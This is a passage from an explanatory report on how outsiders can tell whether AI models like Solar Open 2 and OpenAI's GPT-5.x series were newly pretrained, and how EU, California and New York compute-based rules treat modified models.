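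Upstage reused about 2.4 billion weights if the 2.3 percent refers to the old model, or about 5.8 billion if it refers to the new one. The embedding and output tables are likely candidates, because both models have the same vocabulary size and width. Together, those tables contain about 1.6 billion weights.

The two models are not independent by Zhu and colleagues' definition, since they did not start from entirely separate random weights. But "fine-tune" would be misleading for a model that began with almost entirely random weights, and "continued pretraining" normally means training a whole existing model further. "From scratch" is close, but it leaves out the transfer, which Upstage intended as a head start and says sped up early training.

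The result of a weight test on Solar Open 2 would depend on which weights the tester compared. The transferred weights might still match closely after 12 trillion tokens of training, while the randomly initialized ones should show no relationship. A single score for the whole model could hide the reuse, and a test of the embedding table alone could make the model look like an ordinary descendant.

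Training logs would also be harder to interpret. Upstage cited initial loss in its defence of Solar Open 1, but a transfer like this one could lower a model's initial loss without any copying from another company.

The amount of training is easier to state than the model's origin. With 15 billion active parameters and 12 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three quarters of the compute Upstage had planned for Solar Open 1.

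## A closed-model case: OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

Upstage published enough about Solar Open 2 for outsiders to work out which parts of it were new. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its main GPT models or the number of tokens it trained them on. Outsiders have still argued at length about which of these models share a pretraining run, using evidence from which dated events the models know about, prices, a tokenizer, press leaks and a few remarks by executives. GPT-5.2 is the hardest case. Some analysts think OpenAI pretrained it from scratch, while others think it was another update of a base model that dates back to GPT-4o.

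### Prices and cutoffs

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The table covers the later models that the argument is mainly about. Context length is the largest amount of text a model can process at once.

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Context length (tokens) | Stated knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | $1.25 / $10 | 400,000 | 30 September 2024 |
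| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 | 31 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 / $15 | 1,050,000 | 31 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | $5 / $30 | 1,050,000 | 1 December 2025 |

Price and knowledge cutoff both change between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and again between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Many analysts therefore think GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were newly pretrained, and treat GPT-5.4 as GPT-5.2 with more reinforcement learning.

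Prices alone would not support that reading. The input price rose by 40 percent from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and by 43 percent from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so anyone who takes the first increase as a sign of a new model has to explain the second. The longer context is one possible explanation, since long inputs take more memory to process. OpenAI said it charged more for GPT-5.2 because the model was more capable, and a company can charge more for a better model even if it costs no more to run.

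The cutoff is also ambiguous. GPT-5.2 came out 102 days after its stated cutoff. If OpenAI had waited to start a fresh run until it had the newest text, it would have had to fit pretraining, post-training and safety testing into those 102 days. It more likely added the newest text late in training, whether or not the earlier pretraining was new. The cutoff therefore mainly reflects the last stage in which the model was trained on large amounts of recent text.

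### How accuracy-by-date curves work

Outsiders can measure how well a model answers questions about each month before its stated cutoff. They turn off web search, ask about events whose dates are known, such as the deaths of public figures, and plot the share of correct answers by the month of the event.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on text collected up to October 2023. The model's accuracy on questions about events will decline over the last months before that date, because little had been written about those months when the text was collected. If the developer later adds text from 2024 in mid-training, accuracy rises again for early 2024, but a dip may remain in late 2023. Every model built on the same base and the same added text should then have a dip in the same place, while a model pretrained from scratch on all the text mixed together should not.

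*LLMLagBench* (2025) turns this idea into a benchmark and finds that many models have several partial cutoffs, which correspond to different phases of training. PELCRA's *LLMLagBench* website describes more than 1,700 questions about events reported between January 2021 and October 2025. Nobody could have answered them accurately before the news came out. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the correct one.

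An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the average score changes. It divides the sequence into stretches and adds a break only if the break improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. For illustration, take nine monthly scores:

1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1

With no breaks, the total squared error over the nine months is 3.06. One break after the sixth month cuts the error to 0.415, and another after the third month cuts it to 0.04. With a penalty of 0.2 per break, two breaks give the lowest total, 0.44 compared with 0.615 for one. With a penalty of 0.5, one break gives the lowest total, 0.915 compared with 1.04 for two. The higher penalty would therefore remove the partial cutoff after the third month from the results, even though the scores are the same.

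Small samples make monthly accuracy noisy. If a month has 50 questions and the model's true accuracy is 50 percent, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. A dip in a single month could therefore easily be chance, but a dip that lasts half a year is hard to explain that way.

### What the curves show for OpenAI's models

In January 2026, an outside researcher posted curves based on this kind of question for several OpenAI models. The curves suggested that OpenAI had made GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by adding newer data to a base that went back to GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.2 was different. After the release of GPT-5.5, another analyst repeated the experiment with more models.

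In the later plot, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 look like one family. Their accuracy falls in late 2023, which fits OpenAI's stated October 2023 cutoff for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also have knowledge of the first half of 2024, which is consistent with a shared mid-training update. Separate evidence from the transfer of preferences between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also links those two models, so the method gives the expected result for at least one pair whose relationship is fairly well established.

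GPT-5.2's accuracy does not dip for events in late 2023. It is lower than the older models' accuracy even for 2022 and 2023, and it falls from about 50 percent for events in mid-2024 to below 10 percent for events in mid-2025. Those who think GPT-5.2 was newly pretrained infer that OpenAI mixed the early 2024 text into the main run this time, then added the most recent text in a mid-training stage that worked badly. GPT-5.4's accuracy has a peak in early 2025 that is missing from GPT-5.3-Codex, the model between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so OpenAI may have redone the mid-training without changing the stated cutoff.

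GPT-5.5 has a different curve. Its knowledge appears to run out around the end of 2024, almost a year before its stated cutoff of 1 December 2025. Text from 2025 may have made up only a small part of its training data, or the questions may have been too obscure for the model to learn the answers from the limited coverage available.

### Objections to the curves

A model's score can fall because it declines to answer more questions, even if it knows as much as before. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the questions and gets 60 percent of those right, for a score of 54 percent. If post-training then makes it answer only 45 percent of the questions, and it still gets 60 percent of those right, its score falls to 27 percent. GPT-5.2's accuracy in the January plot was about half of GPT-5.1's, and one critic attributed the drop to training that discouraged guessing.

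The researcher replied with a second plot, showing how often each model had said it didn't know. GPT-5.2 declined to answer far too rarely to explain the drop. The objection is also weaker against the position of a dip than against the height of a curve, because a model that became equally cautious about every year would score lower throughout but still show the dip in late 2023.

A model can also make errors because it treats the wrong date as the current one. If GPT-5.2 behaves as though the date were mid-2024, it may answer that someone who died in 2025 is still alive, even if the obituary was in its training data. Its low accuracy for that period could then come from post-training or from the wording of the questions. A wrong assumed date would not explain the missing dip in 2023.

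The most serious objection is that the curves reflect training data rather than weights. If OpenAI had pretrained GPT-5 from scratch on GPT-4o's old dataset and then added the same newer text, its curve could look just like GPT-5.1's. Conversely, a long enough mid-training run with plenty of 2023 text could fill in an old dip. Moonshot's second 15 trillion tokens for Kimi K2.5 show that continued pretraining can be that large. The matching curves from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 are good evidence of a shared data pipeline and somewhat weaker evidence of shared weights. GPT-5.2's curve makes a light update of the old base unlikely but doesn't rule out a heavy one.

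One critic also doubted that GPT-4o belongs in the group, because OpenAI built it to handle audio as well as text and images, and GPT-5 does not handle audio. This is weak evidence against a common origin, because a developer can drop an ability from a later version without pretraining again.

### The tokenizer argument about GPT-5

GPT-5 uses o200k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Soon after GPT-5's release, some people took this as proof that the two models shared a base model. The tokenizer has well-known flaws, including long tokens made of Chinese spam phrases, and these people argued that OpenAI would surely have replaced it before paying for a new pretraining run.

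A matching tokenizer is almost no evidence that two OpenAI models share a base model. OpenAI's public tokenizer library assigns GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k_base, to GPT-4.5, which came from a separate and much larger pretraining run, and to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which the company says it newly pretrained. A developer has reasons to keep even a flawed tokenizer, since customers' token counts stay the same and existing datasets and software continue to work. The most prominent proponent of the tokenizer argument later conceded that OpenAI could have trained a new base model of about GPT-4o's size with the old tokenizer.

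The conclusion may still be right, because the accuracy curves support it independently. A changed tokenizer, as in Claude Opus 4.7, would be more informative.

### The argument from serving costs

Another argument is that companies should replace their base models often to save money. Answering users' requests costs a leading developer billions of dollars a year, while a single training run costs tens or hundreds of millions, so a new model that is cheaper to run can soon recover its training cost.

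The argument's main example is GPT-5.1. Suppose OpenAI spends $6 billion a year on serving its models and GPT-5 accounts for half of that, or $250 million a month. If a newly pretrained GPT-5.1 is 40 percent cheaper to run than GPT-5, OpenAI saves $100 million in the first month. The model would be worth training even if OpenAI replaced it after that month, provided developing it cost less than an extra $100 million. With figures like these, a new base model every two to six months could make sense.

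The 40 percent figure assumes that the cost of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, halving every 3.6 months. The argument's author also considered a threefold annual decline reasonable. At that rate, a model three months newer would be about 24 percent cheaper to run, and the monthly saving would shrink to $60 million.

Critics replied that much of the decline in cost doesn't require a new base model. Better post-training can make an old, small model as capable as a larger one, and newer chips make every model cheaper to serve. Only the part of the saving that comes from a better architecture or better pretraining is evidence of a new pretraining run.

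The cost of the final run also excludes most of the work behind it. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research and development compute budget, which covers experiments as well as final runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Post-training tuned to the old base can also work less well on a new one, and researchers need time to fix it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI chose to put more into post-training, where extra compute brought larger improvements.

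If the common reading of the accuracy curves is correct, OpenAI used one base model for its flagship models for 18 months, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. OpenAI might have been able to afford frequent retraining, according to the cost argument, but apparently chose not to. The author, too, had little confidence in the conclusion.

### What SemiAnalysis reported

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, made the best-known claim about OpenAI's pretraining. Its *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 28 November 2025) stated, without giving a source, that since GPT-4o OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run "that was broadly deployed for a new frontier model".

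The claim is narrower than many people who repeated it assumed. It is compatible with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained but never made its main model, and with new pretraining of smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini. If accurate, it implies that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did not come from a new full-scale pretraining run. It can't establish whether GPT-5.2 did, because OpenAI released that model 13 days after the claim appeared.

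When GPT-5.5 came out, SemiAnalysis's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) called it the first release based on a pretraining run codenamed Spud and OpenAI's first new scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5. The article added in brackets "sorry garlic doesn't count". Garlic is the codename of another OpenAI model, and the remark suggests that the model involved some new pretraining, but not on a larger scale.

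### Garlic and the dispute over GPT-5.2

The name Garlic became public about ten days before GPT-5.2's release. The Information's *OpenAI Developing 'Garlic' Model to Counter Google's Recent Gains* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told colleagues about a new language model that did well on internal coding and reasoning tests. The article guessed that a version might appear as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 by early 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New 'Garlic' AI Model*, Garlic included fixes for problems OpenAI had while pretraining an earlier model, Shallotpeat.

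On the day GPT-5.2 was released, Fortune (2025) identified it as Garlic, citing The Information. If this is right, GPT-5.2 probably came from a new pretraining run. An OpenAI executive told Fortune that the company had been building the model "for many months", but that would also be true of long mid-training and post-training.

The dates don't establish that GPT-5.2 was Garlic. The Information described Garlic separately from a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to launch, and GPT-5.2 may have been that other model. Some analysts think GPT-5.2 came from Shallotpeat and that Garlic became GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4. Others think both names refer to experiments to prepare for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 would still have a new base on the first two of these readings, but might not on the third.

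People who consider GPT-5.2 newly pretrained also point to hardware. OpenAI designed GPT-4o for servers with 640 gigabytes of fast memory, and by late 2025 it had access to servers with more than twice that, which would have made a larger model practical. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, described the GPT-5.2 series as built on a new architecture. That is consistent with a new pretraining run, but an architecture can also change without one, as when Zhipu replaced GLM-5's attention mechanism partway through training.

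The evidence on size is mixed. Larger models usually do better on questions about obscure facts, but GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessors on questions about deaths in 2022 and 2023. If OpenAI did pretrain a larger model, something else must have reduced its recall, such as different training data or problems in post-training.

Sceptics think OpenAI made GPT-5.2 by applying more reinforcement learning to an old base, as it had already done several times. They would expect that approach to produce large gains on reasoning tests and slight losses elsewhere. They consider GPT-5.5 the first real break from it.

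OpenAI has not said publicly whether GPT-5.2 had a new base, and no later disclosure appears to have settled the matter. Kan and colleagues mention Garlic but don't identify it as GPT-5.2. The evidence makes a new pretraining run somewhat more likely than not, but a long update of the old base remains possible.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-5.5

The evidence for GPT-5.5 is much better, because a senior executive addressed the question directly. Before the release, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about Spud. Brockman described it "as a new base, as a new pre-train" that drew on about two years of research (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

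Brockman most plausibly meant that Spud was newly pretrained, because he called it "a new pre-train" straight after describing pretraining as the stage that produces a base model. His phrase "new base" would be ambiguous by itself, since DeepSeek used a similar name for a mid-trained model. Some listeners found the wording "I think of Spud as" suspiciously indirect and wondered whether OpenAI had only done a lot of reinforcement learning on an old base, but the doubled price, the later cutoff and the new accuracy curve all suggest a new pretraining run.

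The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* calls the model OpenAI's first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, which implies that none of the company's models in between had a fully retrained base. The article repeats the claim without attributing it to anyone. The main text of OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), doesn't include this claim. It says that OpenAI designed the model together with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems and used them for training, but doesn't specify which stages of training.

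If GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, then GPT-5.2 was not newly pretrained. If GPT-5.5 was only the first increase in scale, as Kan and colleagues wrote, GPT-5.2 could have come from a new pretraining run about the same size as GPT-4o's. Brockman's remark is compatible with both. The headline is unsourced, so citing it as OpenAI's own account would not settle the question.

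Even the hardware claims are hard to interpret. OpenAI and Nvidia linked GPT-5.5's training to a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips. Kan and colleagues wrote that the claim referred only to reinforcement learning and that the training never used the whole cluster. An outsider who estimated pretraining compute by multiplying 100,000 chips by several months would have gotten a figure that was far too high.

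OpenAI said less about its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether Astra was a new pretraining run, Brockman declined to discuss internal details but called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Since "run" could mean pretraining, reinforcement learning or both, his answer is evidence of large-scale training but doesn't establish whether Astra was newly pretrained. SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model codenamed Doug (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*). That report makes it more plausible that later models will have a new base, but it doesn't show that Astra has one.

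### Combining the clues

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case only if they are independent. GPT-5.2's later cutoff and different accuracy curve are not independent, because a large change in the training data would produce both. Such a change is likely in a new pretraining run but can also happen in mid-training.

All the numbers that follow are invented to show the calculation. Suppose OpenAI overhauls its data in 90 percent of fresh runs and 30 percent of updates to an old base. After an overhaul, there is a 90 percent chance that the cutoff moves by most of a year and, separately, a 90 percent chance that the shape of the curve changes. Without an overhaul, each has a 10 percent chance. The probability of a much later cutoff in a fresh run is then

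0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and in an update it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The same figures apply to the curve. To find the probability of seeing both clues together, the chances within each case have to be multiplied first:

fresh run: 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.73

update: 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25

Suppose also that OpenAI follows 60 percent of fresh runs and 30 percent of updates with a price increase of around 40 percent, regardless of what happens to the data.

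| Evidence | Probability if newly pretrained | Probability if updated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much later cutoff | 82% | 34% | 2.4 |
| Different accuracy curve | 82% | 34% | 2.4 |
| Later cutoff and different curve together | 73% | 25% | 2.9 |
| Price about 40 percent higher | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |

The cutoff and the curve together give a ratio of 2.9, only a little more than the 2.4 for either alone, because either clue already makes a data overhaul likely. Multiplying 2.4 by 2.4 to get 5.8 would wrongly treat the two clues as independent.

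If updates are three times as common as fresh runs, the starting odds of a fresh run are 1 to 3. Counting all three clues separately raises them to about 3.9 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Counting the shared cause once gives 1.9 to 1, or 66 percent. The price may not be independent either, since a company that has improved its data may charge more for the better model. That dependence would lower the probability further.

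The conclusion depends just as much on the starting odds. If someone assumes that OpenAI updates an old base six times for every new pretraining run, the same evidence leaves the two explanations about equally likely. So two people can accept every observation about GPT-5.2 and still disagree about whether it was newly pretrained.

News reports can also share a cause. Fortune and eWeek both based their Garlic coverage on The Information's reporting, so the three articles amount to one leak. If that leak has a likelihood ratio of 3, the three articles together also have a ratio of 3, not the 27 you would get by treating them as independent.

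## What the evidence is worth to laws based on training compute

The dispute over whether GPT-5.2 was newly pretrained could affect when OpenAI must comply with the European Union's AI Act. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market before that date. The later deadline also covers any later changes to those models. If GPT-5.2 is another update of the base behind GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, OpenAI would appear to have until August 2027. If OpenAI pretrained it from scratch, the duties applied from the day of its release.

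Whether a model was newly pretrained would matter less in California and New York, where the main legal test is how much compute went into the model in total. Outsiders can detect shared weights much better than they can measure compute, so their evidence helps far more with legal questions about whether a model was built from an earlier one than with questions about total compute.

### How the EU decides which models are new

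The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They still appear to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, lists no change to the compute rules, and the Commission's website still offered the 2025 text in August 2026.

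The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is legally presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run that gives it general abilities. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model, and the guidelines set no upper limit on it. As Orrick points out, the final version makes explicit that the compute test for new models applies only to other companies. Kimi K2.5 would therefore count as the same model as Kimi K2, unless the Commission decided that Moonshot's training on a second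 15 trillion tokens was a separate large pretraining run. The provider must still keep the model's documentation and any systemic risk assessment up to date.

A downstream modifier, a company that changes a model made by another, becomes the provider of the result if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modifier used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The table applies the test to three models for which the developers have published token counts:

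| Model after added training | Added compute as a share of the original | If the original developer does it | If another company does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 6% | Same model | No new provider |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 31% | Same model | No new provider, but only just |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | Same model | The company becomes a provider |

The original developers did the training in all three cases, so none of it produced a new model in the Commission's sense. If another company had trained Kimi K2 on the same 15 trillion tokens, it would have become the provider of a new model. A weight test would give the same result whichever company did the training. Sometimes it isn't clear who did the training, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API. The Commission decides such cases individually, and an important factor is who controls the weights.

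Qwen2.5-Coder's result also depends on how accurate the figures are. The Commission accepts compute estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent. If the figures for the original and the added training were each off by 30 percent in opposite directions, the true share could be as low as 16 percent or as high as 57 percent.

The guidelines are also unclear about modifications of already modified models. Suppose three companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they received. The final model has had 2.2 times the compute of the model the first company received. But if "original" means the model each company received, none of the three has passed the one-third mark.

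### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

Most makers of closed models don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed limit:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of 10²⁵, if the original model has systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of 10²³, if it doesn't

These limits are normally stricter than the one-third test, because the original model's training compute usually exceeds the threshold used to set the limit. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so another company could have added about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider. If DeepSeek had kept its parameter and token counts secret, the limit might have been about 33 times lower. The roughly 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training that DeepSeek later added to make V3.1 would then have been well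 over the limit, although it was only 6 percent of the original.

Outside estimates of a closed model's compute could therefore affect a modifier's legal position. It's unclear how accurate they would have to be. Epoch AI allows a factor of three in either direction even for its confident estimates, a far wider margin than the Commission's 30 percent. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission acknowledges the difficulty but expects few current modifications to reach the one-third mark.

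### What the EU total includes

The Commission counts compute in two ways. For the 10²³ test, and for modifications of models without systemic risk, it counts only the compute that directly updates the weights. For the 10²⁵ test, it counts all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

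Generating text can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a teacher model with 32 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 1 trillion of them. Each token takes one forward pass, with two operations per active parameter, so generating the text takes 2 × 32 billion × 10 trillion, or 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a student of the same size on the tokens kept takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. An outsider who estimated compute from the student's size and token count would miss more than three quarters of the total.

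Developers can leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, run evaluations and failed experiments, and train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

A developer that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them. Kimi K2.5's total is therefore about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training, twice what it would have been if Moonshot had trained new weights on the same 15 trillion tokens. The guidelines don't explain how much of that compute to count if a developer reuses only a small part of an older model, as Upstage did for Solar Open 2.

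Providers have to estimate the model's total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If they expect it to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, state the estimate to two significant digits, and explain how they arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, they have to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's lifecycle, because mid-training or reinforcement learning could still take it over the threshold.

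### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer applies to an earlier model. A model below the threshold after pretraining can therefore cross it in post-training.

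Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law has no equivalent of the one-third rule, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. If GPT-5.2 is above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have to publish a report for a similar release of either a newly pretrained or a substantially modified model.

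New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to on 27 March 2026, will take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same threshold as California's law, counts later training the same way and requires a report on the same occasions.

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the original New York law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed this provision. Proof of distillation would therefore no longer be enough to bring the distilled model under the law. A regulator would have to show that the model's own training exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

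There was no comparable federal law when Hochul signed the amendments, according to Cooley, and the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Both state laws are less clear than the EU guidelines about companies that modify someone else's model. They define a frontier developer as one that has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Read literally, this definition excludes a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model. But the original training run counts toward the threshold, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

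Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and someone then applies reinforcement learning that takes another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The added training is 37.5 percent of the original, and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Who does the reinforcement learning | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Still the same model, which already had systemic risk | The model becomes a frontier model |
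| Another company | That company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk | The total passes the threshold, but the company's own share doesn't, so its status is unclear |

### What each kind of evidence can establish

An undeclared pretraining run, a false statement about a model's origin and an undercounted compute total call for different evidence. The table shows what outsiders could establish with each kind:

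| Evidence | An undeclared fresh run | A false statement | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Yes, if the developer calls the model an update but its weights are unrelated to the old ones | Yes, about descent | A minimum, if the ancestor's compute is known |
| Training-order test | No | Yes, about descent, if the original developer has its records | No |
| Architecture | Rarely | Sometimes, about model size | The number of active parameters |
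| Output comparison | No | Rarely on its own | No |
| Tokenizer | No | Rarely on its own | No |
| Accuracy by date | No, but it can show that training continued after a certain date | Yes, about the knowledge cutoff | No |
| Price | No | No | No |
| Number of chips and running time | No | Yes, about implausibly large token counts | A maximum, if the figures are complete |

Weight comparisons are the strongest evidence both for and against a new pretraining run. If a company says it trained a model from scratch but the weights match another company's model, the claim is false. If a provider calls a release an update but AWM gives it a score near zero against the older model, that would suggest a fresh run, unless the developer had disguised the weights, because AWM can detect a model's ancestor even after trillions of tokens of further training. In the EU, the release would then be a new model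 with its own documentation.

A match can also give a minimum for total compute. If a developer builds a new model on one that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the new model is over the EU threshold however little training the developer added. The minimum doesn't help with the one-third rule, which depends on how much training the modifier added.

However, weight tests need open weights, and the open models with published training figures tend to fall below the higher thresholds. GLM-5's pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly two thirds of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ and a fifteenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Many of the models most likely to exceed the American threshold are closed.

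An open model's configuration file provides the active parameter count, one of the two numbers in the compute formula. GLM-5 activates 40 billion parameters per token, so it would have had to train on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and on more than 400 trillion to reach 10²⁶. Pretraining alone is therefore very unlikely to have taken GLM-5 past the American threshold, even if Zhipu understated its token count several times over.

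Hardware figures can more directly rule out that a training run reached a threshold. The 480 chips that Upstage planned to use for Solar Open could have performed only about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, even at peak speed without interruption, so the run couldn't have reached 10²⁵. This calculation is much less useful for the largest companies. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 31 hours and 10²⁶ in 13 days. OpenAI linked GPT-5.5 to a cluster of about this size, so a very large total is plausible but unproven.

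Accuracy-by-date curves can show that a stated knowledge cutoff is wrong. If a model with web search off correctly answers questions about events from long after its stated cutoff, its developer must have trained it on later text. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and this evidence could show that a summary is incomplete.

Output comparisons, tokenizer changes, price increases and leaks mostly justify asking for records. None is reliable enough for a regulator to clear or fine a company. But a mistaken request for records does far less harm than a mistaken fine, so weaker evidence can be enough for a request. In the EU, companies that build products on a model can use such evidence in a reasoned complaint against its provider, and a scientific panel can use it to alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk.

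Evidence that contradicts a company's statement doesn't always prove that the company broke the law. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and prohibits large developers from misrepresenting their compliance with their own safety frameworks. A false claim that a model was newly pretrained would not necessarily fall under either rule.

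### Judging newness by behaviour

The one-third rule is a rough way to identify models whose abilities or risks have changed significantly. A small amount of fine-tuning can make a model much more dangerous, for example by teaching it about biological weapons, while a long training run may change little. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

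Their preferred method estimates a model's ability level in each of four cognitive domains from how well it handles tasks of increasing difficulty. It then adds up the absolute differences between the original and modified models' levels. Suppose one update raises a model's level in the first domain by 0.6 and another raises its level in the second by 0.6. The total distance from the original is then 1.2. If the regulator counted only the largest change in any one domain, the distance would still be 0.6, and a developer could improve each domain in turn without exceeding a limit of, say, 0.7.

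The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers use a measure called chance-adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, if two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and make independent errors, they should both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 90 percent of the questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

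CAPA and ability levels can give different results. A modified model may answer many questions differently but have the same overall abilities, or answer every easy question as before and do much better on hard ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability levels because general-purpose models handle a wide range of tasks, and because CAPA depends more on the tester's choice of benchmark. But ability levels don't measure what a model tends to do. A model could become more willing to help with dangerous requests while its ability levels stay the same, and the researchers leave measuring such tendencies to future work.

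Neither method comes with a threshold for calling a model new. The researchers consider setting one a policy decision, and say it should draw on data about how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. They also expect the testing to be moderately burdensome, so they suggest predicting the change in behaviour from simpler measures, such as the cost of the modification, the compute used, and the amount and variety of data. Nobody has yet shown how well these measures predict that change across common types of modification. The relationship probably differs by type, since removing an ability from a model is much easier than adding one.

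Outsiders could apply a behavioural test to closed models, which is a major advantage over counting compute. But they would need access to both versions, and companies often withdraw old models. A developer could also tune a model to keep its scores within the limit. Above all, a behavioural test doesn't measure whether a model was newly pretrained. A company could pretrain a model from scratch and get nearly the same ability levels as before, or post-train an old model until it behaves like a new one. Under a purely behavioural rule, the Commission might class the first as the same model and the second as a new one, the reverse of what it does now.

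### Records and inspections

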